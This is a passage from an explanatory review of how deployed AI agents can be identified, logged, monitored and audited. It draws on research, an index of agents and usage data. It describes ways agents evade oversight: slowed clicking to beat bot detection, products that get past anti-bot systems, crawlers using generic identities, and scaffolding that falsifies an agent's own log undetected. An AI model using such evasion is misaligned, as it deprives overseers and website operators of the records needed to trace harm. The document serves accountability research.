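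Chan, Ezell and colleagues hoped that many users would choose interfaces built for software because these are simpler and more reliable. That was a good argument while agents struggled with ordinary websites, but Chan, Wei and colleagues saw that agents might improve. They suggested that sites soon start attracting agents to separate channels with faster responses and higher request limits. A site could then close the agents' channel in an emergency, such as a malicious program spreading from agent to agent, and stay open to people. Commercial agents can now operate ordinary websites, so speed and higher limits are probably better incentives than simplicity and reliability.

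Sites can also try to detect agents posing as people. They can use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from software, or look for visitors who click faster than a person could. But CAPTCHAs are unreliable, and an agent can click more slowly to avoid detection. For high-risk actions, Chan, Ezell and colleagues consider asking for proof of human identity. They note that agents might present stolen or fake documents, and they would like ways for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are.

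Identifying agents is also difficult when people download a model and run it on their own hardware, because there is no deployer to attach an identifier. Very large operations usually rent computing power, so cloud companies could ask those customers for proof that their agents carry identifiers. This check would miss a single agent on a home computer, although that agent would still need outside services to do much.

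If those services required identifiers, people who run their own agents would need an easy way to get one. Both 2024 papers point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates for encrypted websites and helped make encryption normal on the web. A similar body could issue identifiers for agents. Request signing already works a little like this, since anyone who controls a web address can publish a key there without asking permission. However, an identifier that anyone can get for free shows only that two requests came from the same source, not that the source behaves well.

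*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents that carry no identifier. An investigator places a distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the agent's vendor then searches its traffic for the canary to find the account responsible. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when the user was not trying to hide. For hostile users, the researchers put the signal into the meaning of the text, so that it survives paraphrasing and filtering it out makes the agent worse at its task. This method avoids registering everyone in advance, but it requires a vendor that can search its own traffic, so it would not find the owner of a model running at home.

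### Surveillance and gatekeeping

The more reliably an identifier works, the more it can reveal about the user. If one agent does a person's shopping, books their medical appointments and answers their messages, information about the agent is practically information about the person. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare a lasting ID to the cookies that track people across websites. They also expect some companies to do more than track users. For example, an advertiser that recognises an agent could try to influence what the agent recommends to its user. A government could also force a deployer to reveal who the user is.

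Several remedies limit what each party sees. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing only totals where totals are enough, and requiring an independent adjudicator's approval before anyone obtains a name. South and colleagues describe credentials that disclose only selected facts, so a traveller could prove to a travel site that an agent may spend €900 without revealing a home address. These credentials need not pass through a central provider that could log every use, but making them as easy to renew and cancel as ordinary login tokens would take extra work.

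The drawback of this privacy is that a scam victim who learns only that the agent came from Tern still needs someone to connect it to a user. A sealed record that a deployer or intermediary opens for good reason is probably the best compromise, but how well it protects people depends on the rules about who may open it.

The other worry is that identification would give large firms control over who can use agents. If banks and shops accepted only agents from a few certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers, even ones that kept excessive logs or served the user's language badly. Chan, Ezell and colleagues propose to begin with voluntary standards and open-source tools, and to require identifiers only for high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. They would also put business uses ahead of personal ones. Chan, Kolt and colleagues add large payments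 and services for contacting people, such as telephone networks. They would let agents without IDs keep using services but limit the number of requests those agents can make.

Another option is to have courts consider identifiers, without making access depend on them. Someone whose privately run agent caused harm might face less liability if the agent had carried an identifier. This would give people a reason to adopt identifiers without letting a bank or a shop decide whose agents may operate.

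Requiring identifiers only for high-risk services seems sensible for fraud and other large, visible harms, since nobody should have to register an agent to look up train times. But it works poorly for harm spread across many small transactions. Chan, Ezell and colleagues worry that agents could subtly favour their own developers' products. If millions of shopping agents did so, each purchase might be too small to require an identifier, and nobody could work out the total harm.

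## Proposals to log and monitor what agents do

An identifier can lead an investigator to the company that runs an agent, but the investigator still has to find out what the agent did. Chan, Ezell and colleagues propose two more measures for this. An activity log stores selected inputs, outputs and actions for later use. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that a person or a program can flag or stop it.

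### Watching and recording

Real-time monitoring can work without storing anything, just as a messaging app's filter can delete abusive messages on arrival without keeping a history of chats. This matters to business customers who do not want a supplier to hold their trade secrets. By 2024 some cloud companies offered language models without logging, provided that they could check for abuse in real time, although Google's version of "no logging" kept logs for 72 hours.

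Monitoring can prevent harm only if the harm is recognisable at the time. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on using certain tools or sending out sensitive data. It can also flag actions that would make a failure more serious, such as a very large payment or the launch of many sub-agents. The deployer could then pause the agent until the user confirms the action, as a bank does with a suspicious card payment. Agents act so fast that software would have to do most of the checking. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that users could ask for human review when the software stops their agent.

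A monitor can detect some problems only by combining information about several agents. For example, one agent moving money between accounts is unremarkable, but thousands doing so at once could overload a bank. Agents that raise and lower their prices together may be colluding.

A log doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it lets people later investigate questions that nobody thought of at the time. If a hiring agent is slightly biased, no single decision gives a monitor grounds to block it, but thousands of stored decisions could reveal the pattern. Investigators could then use what they learn to write a new rule for the monitor.

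### What a useful log holds

Chan, Ezell and colleagues leave the level of detail open, from occasional summaries to a full record of everything an agent does in a high-risk setting. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, are more specific. Their prototype stores eight things about each action:

- what the model proposed to do
- which automatic rules checked the proposal, and with what result
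- whether a person approved it, who that was, and what the request for approval looked like
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and earlier results that the agent drew on
- the versions of the software involved
- which other agent, if any, delegated the task, and with what authority

An agent's requests for approval are worth logging because they show whether the person who approved an action had a fair chance of spotting the problem. A log should also include the user's instructions and any changes to the agent's memory, since an agent can act on a note it saved months earlier.

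Proposals differ on whether to store the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Chan, Ezell and colleagues list it as one possible kind of log. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and model providers may forbid customers to record it. Omitting it is probably a tolerable loss, since Kolt warns that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

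### Reconstructing a wrong eviction notice

Suppose a letting company uses one agent to track rent and another to send letters. In June Ms Osei, the tenant of Flat 12, receives a final notice before eviction, although she has never missed a payment. The two agents' logs contain these entries:

| Entry | Date | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Rent | Manager's instruction: "Keep track of who is behind" |
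| 2 | 3 March | Rent | Searches the bank account for payments labelled by flat number; none for Flat 12 |
| 3 | 3 March | Rent | Saves to memory: "Flat 12 does not pay on time" |
| 4 | 9 June | Rent | Manager's instruction: "Send final notices to anyone who is always late" |
| 5 | 9 June | Rent | Reads its memory and passes Flats 4, 12 and 31 to the letter agent |
| 6 | 9 June | Letter | Shows the manager the three flat numbers; manager approves |
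| 7 | 9 June | Letter | Sends the notices |

An investigator would work backwards. The letter agent sent the notice because Flat 12 was on the list in entry 5. The rent agent put it there because of a saved note, without checking recent payments. The note came from the search in entry 2, and the bank statement stored with that entry includes a payment of the right amount labelled "Osei". Osei had paid, but the agent had searched only for flat numbers.

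The mistake happened 98 days before the harm. If the company had deleted its logs after 90 days, the investigator would have found a damaging note but no record of where it came from. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out that logs may even have to outlast the agent, because a user can replace it with another that has the same memory. An investigator would then have to read both agents' logs as a single record.

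The logs of the rent agent and the letter agent also have to be joined, because the letter agent's log begins with a list of three flats and no reasons for it, while the rent agent's log ends before anyone sends a letter. The Flight Recorder connects such logs by storing, with each delegated action, a code that points to the entry in the other agent's log where the request began. Connecting the logs is harder when two companies run the agents, since each may hold only part of the record and have reasons not to share it.

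### Showing that nobody changed the record

The letting company might alter its log before a tribunal sees it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

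Suppose entry 3 has the hash 7c1e (real hashes are much longer), so entry 4 contains 7c1e. The company later changes the note in entry 3 to "Flat 12 has asked for more time to pay". The new text has the hash b409, which does not match the 7c1e in entry 4, so anyone who checks the chain can see that somebody altered entry 3.

A hash chain exposes tampering only if somebody outside the company holds a recent hash, because a company that controls the whole log could rebuild the chain after changing an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one 32-byte hash for every 100 actions on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions. In tests on artificial logs, their full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms. They consider a blockchain worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party to hold the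 hashes.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by making a coding agent's scaffolding falsify its own log in 28 runs. The scaffolding left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other half. The hash chain passed the check in all 28. Logs can also be incomplete without interference. In 19 of 28 runs, the unmodified research agent SWE-agent saved logs that lacked some of the model's tool calls, because it does not record replies that it rejects.

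Reading logs more carefully only partly solves the problem. Dai and colleagues made one small alteration to each of 115 logs and asked language models and people to spot the altered copies. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another model caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

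Dai and colleagues succeeded in detecting altered logs by keeping a second record, outside the scaffolding, of the messages to and from the model and the programs and files the agent used. Comparing this record with the scaffolding's own log revealed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms among 84 unaltered logs. The tasks were short coding jobs, and a second record is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. However, the model's supplier can provide a further check, and its copies of all 708 model calls in those runs matched the second record exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined came with a log that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it.

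### Whether a log can support a verdict

A genuine log may still lack what an auditor needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five dimensions on which to judge one:

- **Action recoverability:** whether an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** whether the log includes retries, refusals, approvals and handovers as well as completed actions.
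- **Policy checkability:** whether it contains enough to decide if the agent obeyed a particular rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** whether an auditor can follow an action back to the person who started it.
- **Evidence integrity:** how well the log is protected against changes, from level 0 (not at all) to level 3 (digital signatures that outsiders can check).

Policy checkability matters most in practice, because it means a company should decide which rules it wants to check before it decides what to record. If the letting company requires a manager to approve every final notice but its log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents obeyed the rule. More entries of the same kind would not help.

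The integrity scale is less satisfactory. A signature shows who wrote a log and that nobody has changed it since, but software can also sign a false entry that it wrote. A log could therefore reach the highest level and still have the defect that Dai and colleagues exposed.

To measure how far existing software falls short, Nian and colleagues also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and counted 617 security weaknesses, 44% of them critical. Most involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Because these are security weaknesses, not logging weaknesses, they are at best indirect evidence that agents' records are weak. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when the researchers scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version, it classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives. The check of 16 frameworks in *Hearsay*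 is more direct evidence.

The results on speed are more useful. Nian and colleagues tested a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules, and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it recorded only which agent made a call, not the full chain of delegation, so it would not have traced Ms Osei's letter back to the rent agent.

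They also tested a way to work out which agent did what when logs are missing, by hiding statistical signals in the text each agent writes. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with all the agents' names removed, it identified the right agent only 21% to 24% of the time. The method cannot show whether an agent obeyed a rule. The researchers built all three tools themselves and have not yet used them together in a complete audit.

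They claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is too strong, because strict liability does not depend on knowing which agent made the mistake, and a regulator can punish a company for having no records. Good logs matter most when the outcome depends on who was at fault, or when someone has to prevent the same mistake from happening again.

The fault may also predate anything in an agent's log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of a model's whole lifecycle, including the decisions people made about it. Such a record could show who approved a flawed model for release. An investigator could also need the agent's log, because the record would not cover what an agent built on that model later did to a tenant.

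### Storage is the cheap part

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each of which takes 200 actions a day, and stores 5 kilobytes per action. Its logs would take up 10 gigabytes a day, or 1.8 terabytes over 180 days, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The Flight Recorder's tamper protection adds 512 bytes per action, or about 1 gigabyte a day.

If each agent also saved a 500-kilobyte screenshot with every action, the company would store another terabyte a day. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping such content in a separate store and putting only its hash in the log. This keeps the log small, but the company still has to pay for the separate store.

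Paying people to review the alerts would cost far more. The same company's agents take 2 million actions a day. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1.2% of them, as in the test by Nian and colleagues, it would raise 24,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 800 hours, or a day's work for 100 people. The 1.2% comes from only six mistakes in 500 calls, so the true rate could be quite different, but even a rate of 0.12% would require ten full-time reviewers.

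Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the same imbalance in general terms, noting that one more AI action may cost almost nothing while each disputed decision may need individual attention. It argues that organisations respond by keeping up an appearance of responsibility, usually with a human reviewer. Hiring five people to handle 24,000 alarms a day would be an example.

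The loss of privacy is harder to express in money, partly because it falls on people other than the company. The rent agent's log contains the bank payments of every tenant, including those who have no dispute with the company and never chose to deal with an agent. Storing the log for six months costs the company almost nothing but exposes all the tenants to leaks and to uses they did not expect. Data protection principles require an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them, but when harm is delayed, nobody knows in advance how long that is.

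Practitioners seem to worry more about privacy than about storage. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems and asked about barriers to automatic record-keeping. Ten respondents mentioned legal compliance on privacy and consent, and four mentioned difficulties with planning and carrying out the record-keeping. Storage does not appear among the barriers listed. The numbers are small because few people answered in their own words.

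### Calculating responsibility from provenance

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can cause harm even when every component has passed its own safety review, because the harm comes from the combination. It calls for "explicit provenance", a record of how each component and the party behind it contributed to an outcome. The record should make these contributions measurable and traceable, and be available early enough for someone to intervene.

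They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if that party's part were neutralised)

Suppose the wrong notice to Ms Osei had a 60% chance given everything the agents and people did, but only a 10% chance if the supplier of the bank software had matched payments to tenants' names. The supplier's contribution would be 50 percentage points. It would bear a share of the responsibility only if it could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm. Institutions that could have closed the gap and failed to, such as regulators or standards bodies, bear whatever responsibility the parties do not. The shares can therefore always add up to 100%. Under Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, this is impossible for highly autonomous systems when only the participants can hold shares.

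The second probability is hard to estimate because a log records only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. Hu and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the contribution directly, and suggest estimating it with methods such as replaying a run with one part changed. That is feasible for a coding agent on a test computer, but much less so for an agent that has dealt with real tenants and a real bank.

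Their experiments address an easier problem, predicting whether a run will fail. Monitors trained on records from four sets of test tasks could often do this from the early steps of a run, clearly better than chance. In web tasks, for example, an agent that clicked repeatedly without typing anything had a 52% risk of failure. A deployer could use such a warning to pause the agent during the run. But predicting a failure does not show who caused it. When the researchers blame a misdirected search on the developer of an add-on, or a detour to an outside search engine on the platform, they rely on their own judgement of who should have prevented it.

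The full proposal would also be expensive, because somebody would have to test every combination of components that might be active together before deployment. An agent with 20 add-ons that could all run at once has more than a million combinations. Hu and colleagues answer the general complaint about cost by arguing that a lack of trust, not the cost of records, holds agents back. They support this with business surveys and a comparison with self-driving cars, which is some evidence that trust matters but not that this kind of record would create trust.

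### Accountability capture

The main criticism of all these proposals is that keeping records of an activity changes the activity. Chappidi and colleagues develop this criticism from the work of Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it, a process he called capture. Chappidi and colleagues use the term accountability capture for cases where an organisation does this in order to be accountable.

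The process has five phases. In analysis, the letting company would divide its work into units that a computer can record, such as payments, approvals and notices. In articulation, it would decide how the units fit together, for instance that an approval comes before every notice. In imposition, it would make staff work that way. In instrumentation, software would collect the records, and staff would begin to adjust their behaviour to it. In elaboration, managers would analyse the records, combine them with other records and revise the system.

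Logging can narrow oversight to what the log records. Perhaps the caretaker knows that Ms Osei pays under her surname, and managers used to ask the caretaker before they sent a notice. The new log has no field for that conversation, so managers who are judged by the log may stop having it. An auditor would then check that every notice had an approval without learning that a better safeguard had disappeared.

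Chappidi and colleagues give the example of companies that use employees' badges to track office attendance. Some employees responded by "coffee badging", or coming in briefly and then leaving. Amazon then redefined an office visit as at least two hours, which required a new kind of record.

Their survey suggests that such effects are fairly common. Of the 100 respondents, 22 said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described people who changed information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. 47% said their organisations also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

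But of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive, and some said that staff had become more careful. The researchers recruited their sample through an online platform, most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and the questions covered algorithmic systems in general. The results therefore show that these effects occur, but not how often they would occur with agents. Logs of what agents do also record the people who instruct them and approve their actions, and those people might resent it.

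Chan, Ezell and colleagues propose access limits that answer part of this criticism. They would restrict how much detail somebody sees and how many records. The detail could range from overall statistics, through records without names, to records that identify people. Somebody could see all the records, the results of approved searches, or particular records for which they have shown a compelling need. Each party should get the minimum that its legitimate purpose requires.

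In the eviction case, a housing regulator might see only how many notices the agents sent and how many the company withdrew. Ms Osei's lawyer could get the seven entries that concern Flat 12, with the other tenants' payments removed. The company's own managers would need a reason to look up what a particular employee had approved, which would make it harder to use the log to judge employees' performance. The Flight Recorder can support this selective access because it encrypts each action separately and can give an auditor the keys to three actions out of a thousand. A court could still order the company to hand over a key that decrypts a whole batch of actions.

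These limits address surveillance much better than distortion, because they apply only once a record exists, and the conversation with the caretaker was never recorded. The remedy for distortion is to compare the log with how people actually work, and Chappidi and colleagues suggest regular checks that the recorded categories describe the activity properly. These checks take more of people's time, but a company that skips them may record the wrong things in detail.

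### Agents without a deployer

The proposals described so far rely on a deployer to keep the log. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) trace who holds usage data under different arrangements. If an application uses a model hosted by another company, both the application's developer and the host receive the data, although customers may expect the host not to look at them. The same is true if the developer rents a cloud company's service to run a freely downloadable model. But if people run such a model on their own computers, the data are scattered among many small operators and are hard to collect.

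As with identifiers, Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask large customers to prove that they keep logs. Tool providers already have good reasons to record requests, such as detecting abuse of their services.

If Ms Osei's landlord ran both agents on a computer at home, the bank would have a record of the search and the delivery company a record of the letter, but only the landlord's computer would hold the note that connected them. The two outside records would still be independent of the landlord, so they could confirm or contradict whatever log the landlord produced.

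Requiring more than this would put privacy at risk. A few cloud companies serve most of the market, so requiring them to monitor their customers would come close to requiring them to monitor much of society. The companies could infer sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong, and might not keep it secure. Stricter duties are easier to justify for large operations, because the potential harm is greater and the operators are usually businesses. For a single agent on a home computer, investigators will probably have only the records of the services it used.

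## What public records and usage data show about deployed agents

Proposals for identifiers and logs do not show how much companies already disclose. Academic researchers compile the AI Agent Index, a public database that is the main attempt to find out. Model companies, website networks and security firms also hold usage data on agents, and a few have published some of it.

### Two editions of the AI Agent Index

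Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, described 67 systems available at the end of 2024. They selected systems using the four characteristics of agency from Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper and filled in 33 fields for each. They asked the developers for corrections, and 36% replied. Developers were fairly open about how their systems worked, with 70% releasing documentation and 49% releasing code. But only 13 of the 67 systems had a public safety policy, and only six had published results of outside safety tests. Casper and colleagues did not rank developers, partly because a scorecard might encourage companies to publish superficial information.

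The 2025 edition, presented at FAccT in 2026, covers fewer agents in more depth. Staufer and colleagues used language models to suggest 95 candidates, then applied three sets of rules. An agent had to meet all four of their conditions for agency. It also had to be prominent, which meant 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of leading AI companies. Finally, it had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. This last rule excluded agents built only for coding or legal work and agents that companies use internally. It would also exclude a specialised hiring agent, even one that rejected many applicants.

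Thirty agents passed the screening, and seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each, 1,350 in all, from public sources such as manuals, company policies and demonstrations. Each researcher covered the same fields for all 30 agents to keep the judgements comparable, and a second researcher checked every entry. They sometimes opened accounts to look at an agent's interface, but they did not test its behaviour. The companies had four weeks to correct the drafts, and substantive comments came in for only four of the 30 agents. The overall response rate was 23%, down from 36% for the first edition. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to the academic groups in the first edition, which had replied more often.

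The two editions of the AI Agent Index can't show whether openness improved during 2025, because the inclusion rules changed and, according to the index's *Further Details*, only nine fields stayed the same. In June 2026 the index's website still presented the 2025 edition as current.

### What outsiders can learn about an agent

Several of the 45 fields are directly relevant to traceability. One is about the user-agent string, text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself to a website.

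| Finding in the 2025 edition | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Stable user-agent string and internet addresses published for checking | 7 |
| Chrome-like user-agent string and a home or local internet address | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed web requests | 1 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
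| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

A travel site could check a booking request against the user-agent strings and IP addresses that seven of the agents' developers publish. The site needs to check both, because anyone can copy a string. Anthropic publishes names for its web bots but no fixed IP addresses, because the bots use its service providers' addresses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the agents that signed its requests, but other software was also signing requests by September 2026.

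The makers of Browser Use advertise that their agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant, and so need not obey robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. This comparison may fairly describe the user's purpose, but it does not help website operators who later need to know whether a person or a program placed an order.

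The usage monitoring figure describes what users can see, according to public documentation, so a deployer could store every trajectory and still be among the 12. Ten agents show the user a detailed trace of their actions, but those traces may not be stored.

Of the ten agents without a documented way to stop them, Staufer and colleagues single out four that run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager who wanted to stop one malfunctioning purchasing agent would also have to stop the agents that were working properly.

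Safety information was the scarcest. Eight fields covered safeguards, tests and known incidents, and 135 of their 240 entries had no public information. In the other 37 fields, about 8% of entries were blank. The share of safety entries with no public information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent that can also do general tasks, was the only product with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

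The paper is inconsistent about how many agents have their own system card, a document that describes a system's tests and risks. Its main findings list four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The sample entry for Claude Code suggests one reason. It cites safety tests from the card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5. That card has a section on misuse of agents, but whether it counts as a card for Claude Code is debatable. Two is probably the better count of documents about a particular agent, while four better reflects how many agents have any published safety tests of agentic behaviour. Either number is low, given that the researchers put 13 of the 30 agents at the highest levels of autonomy.

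### "None found" and "none"

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. A company that tested its agent every week but shared the results only with customers under a confidentiality agreement would be marked "None found", as would one that had never run a test. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues warn that the other companies may have frameworks they do not document publicly.

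The request for corrections explained what "None found" meant, so every company had a chance to fill the gaps. The lack of replies is weak evidence that there was nothing to add, because a company could have ignored the email or preferred not to publish its test results. Whether a company has unpublished results or none at all sometimes matters less for accountability than it seems, because a customer choosing between two agents, or a journalist investigating one, cannot use a test report that stays inside the company.

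Even when a field is filled in, it may contain only a company's claim. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tried to break into Breeze, but gave no method or results. Perplexity publishes user-agent strings for its bots, but Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic identities to get around blocks.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Companies that run agents can observe their use directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The researchers measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

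The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in a month. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that divides a job among sub-agents may take less time while doing more on its own.

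By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

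That is plausible, but the interruption rate is a rough measure of supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. They stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was a heavy user from the start, so beginners may not all develop the same habits. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run until the agent stopped on its own, and the data do not show how many of those turns contained a mistake that an attentive person would have caught.

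The agent provided some of the supervision by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The shift away from approvals suggests that many users find them tiresome. But the study did not compare the harm done with and without approvals, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding such a rule.

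Anthropic later analysed Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, covering about 400,000 sessions and 235,000 people, and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Outside firms can also study Claude Code use if they have customers' data. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code activity data with GitHub records, and defines a turn as everything between one human input and the next.

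### A million actions seen one at a time

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies built on its models. About half were for software engineering. The Claude model classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as involving a person in some way. It classified only 0.8% as irreversible actions, such as sending a customer an email.

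The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the model was nearly always right when it classified an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. So 73% is an upper bound on the involvement visible in the data. The true figure could be higher, because a customer's staff might review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its models ordered ever took place.

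Some human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where people might most want it. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes more work. They may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a company whose agents take 2 million actions a day would take 16,000 a day that it could not undo. Classifying an action as irreversible also depends on facts outside the call. For example, a model classifying an instruction to delete 2,140 client records would have no information that the clinics kept backups for only seven days.

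The most important limitation for tracing harm is that Anthropic cannot reliably group these calls into sessions. If an agent on its models had saved the mistaken note about Ms Osei in March and used it in June, Anthropic would see two unrelated requests. The problem probably extends well beyond Anthropic, because nearly all the agents in the 2025 Index rely on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and many are made by separate businesses.

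Researchers can sometimes reconstruct sessions from individual requests. *SMetric* (2026) studied two hours of traffic from a commercial coding-agent service, on two clusters of thousands of processors each. The requests carried no session identifier, so the researchers worked out afterwards which ones belonged together. Their task was easier than Anthropic's because all the traffic came from one coding product, while Anthropic's customers build thousands of different systems. Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each session an identifier, which would make such reconstruction unnecessary.

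### Counting agents on the web

Website networks and security firms see agents as visitors to websites. They usually classify a visitor by its declared name, internet address and behaviour. They do not depend on the agent's developer for data, but most of them sell tools for managing bots, so they gain when customers worry about bots.

In *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report*, the security company HUMAN Security (2026) analysed more than a quadrillion interactions with its customers' sites and apps during 2025. It divided AI-driven traffic into crawlers that collect training data, scrapers that fetch current information for AI products, and agents that navigate pages, fill in forms or buy things. Agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, but from a tiny base, and in December 2025 it still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Fortune (2026) used the growth figure to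 illustrate a surge it called "massive everywhere you look".

About 77% of the agents' activity was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages, 5% on login pages and 2.3% on checkout pages. The checkout figure shows only that agents reached the page. A person may have approved the payment, so the figure doesn't confirm HUMAN Security's claim that agents now complete purchases by themselves. It could also understate the share of shopping trips that ended in a purchase, since an agent may look at thirty products before buying one.

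Agentic traffic continued to grow in 2026, but unevenly. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that traffic rose 14.8% in June and fell in July. The next monthly edition reports that it then grew 27% in August to a new high. A second firm, DataDome, found a 45% increase over the second quarter, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests*.

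On 3 June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content, as PPC Land reported. This figure covers every kind of bot, including search engines and simple scripts that use no AI. However, SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed all of it to AI agents, and Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear also called it agent traffic in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on Cloudflare's blog.

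The share also depends on which requests are included. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also draws on Cloudflare's data, puts bots at 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026. The figures probably differ because a person's browser also loads a page's images and scripts, which many bots skip. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare reported that AI bots other than Google's main crawler made 4.2% of requests for web pages. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives a similar figure from TollBit, a company that works with publishers: one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, up from one for every 200 at the start of that year.

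| Data from | Traffic included | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | All bots, in requests for web content | 57.4% |
| Cloudflare, July to September 2026 | All bots, in all web requests | 35.5% |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | AI bots except Google's main crawler, in requests for web pages | 4.2% |
| TollBit, late 2025 | AI bots, in visits to publishers' sites | About 3% |
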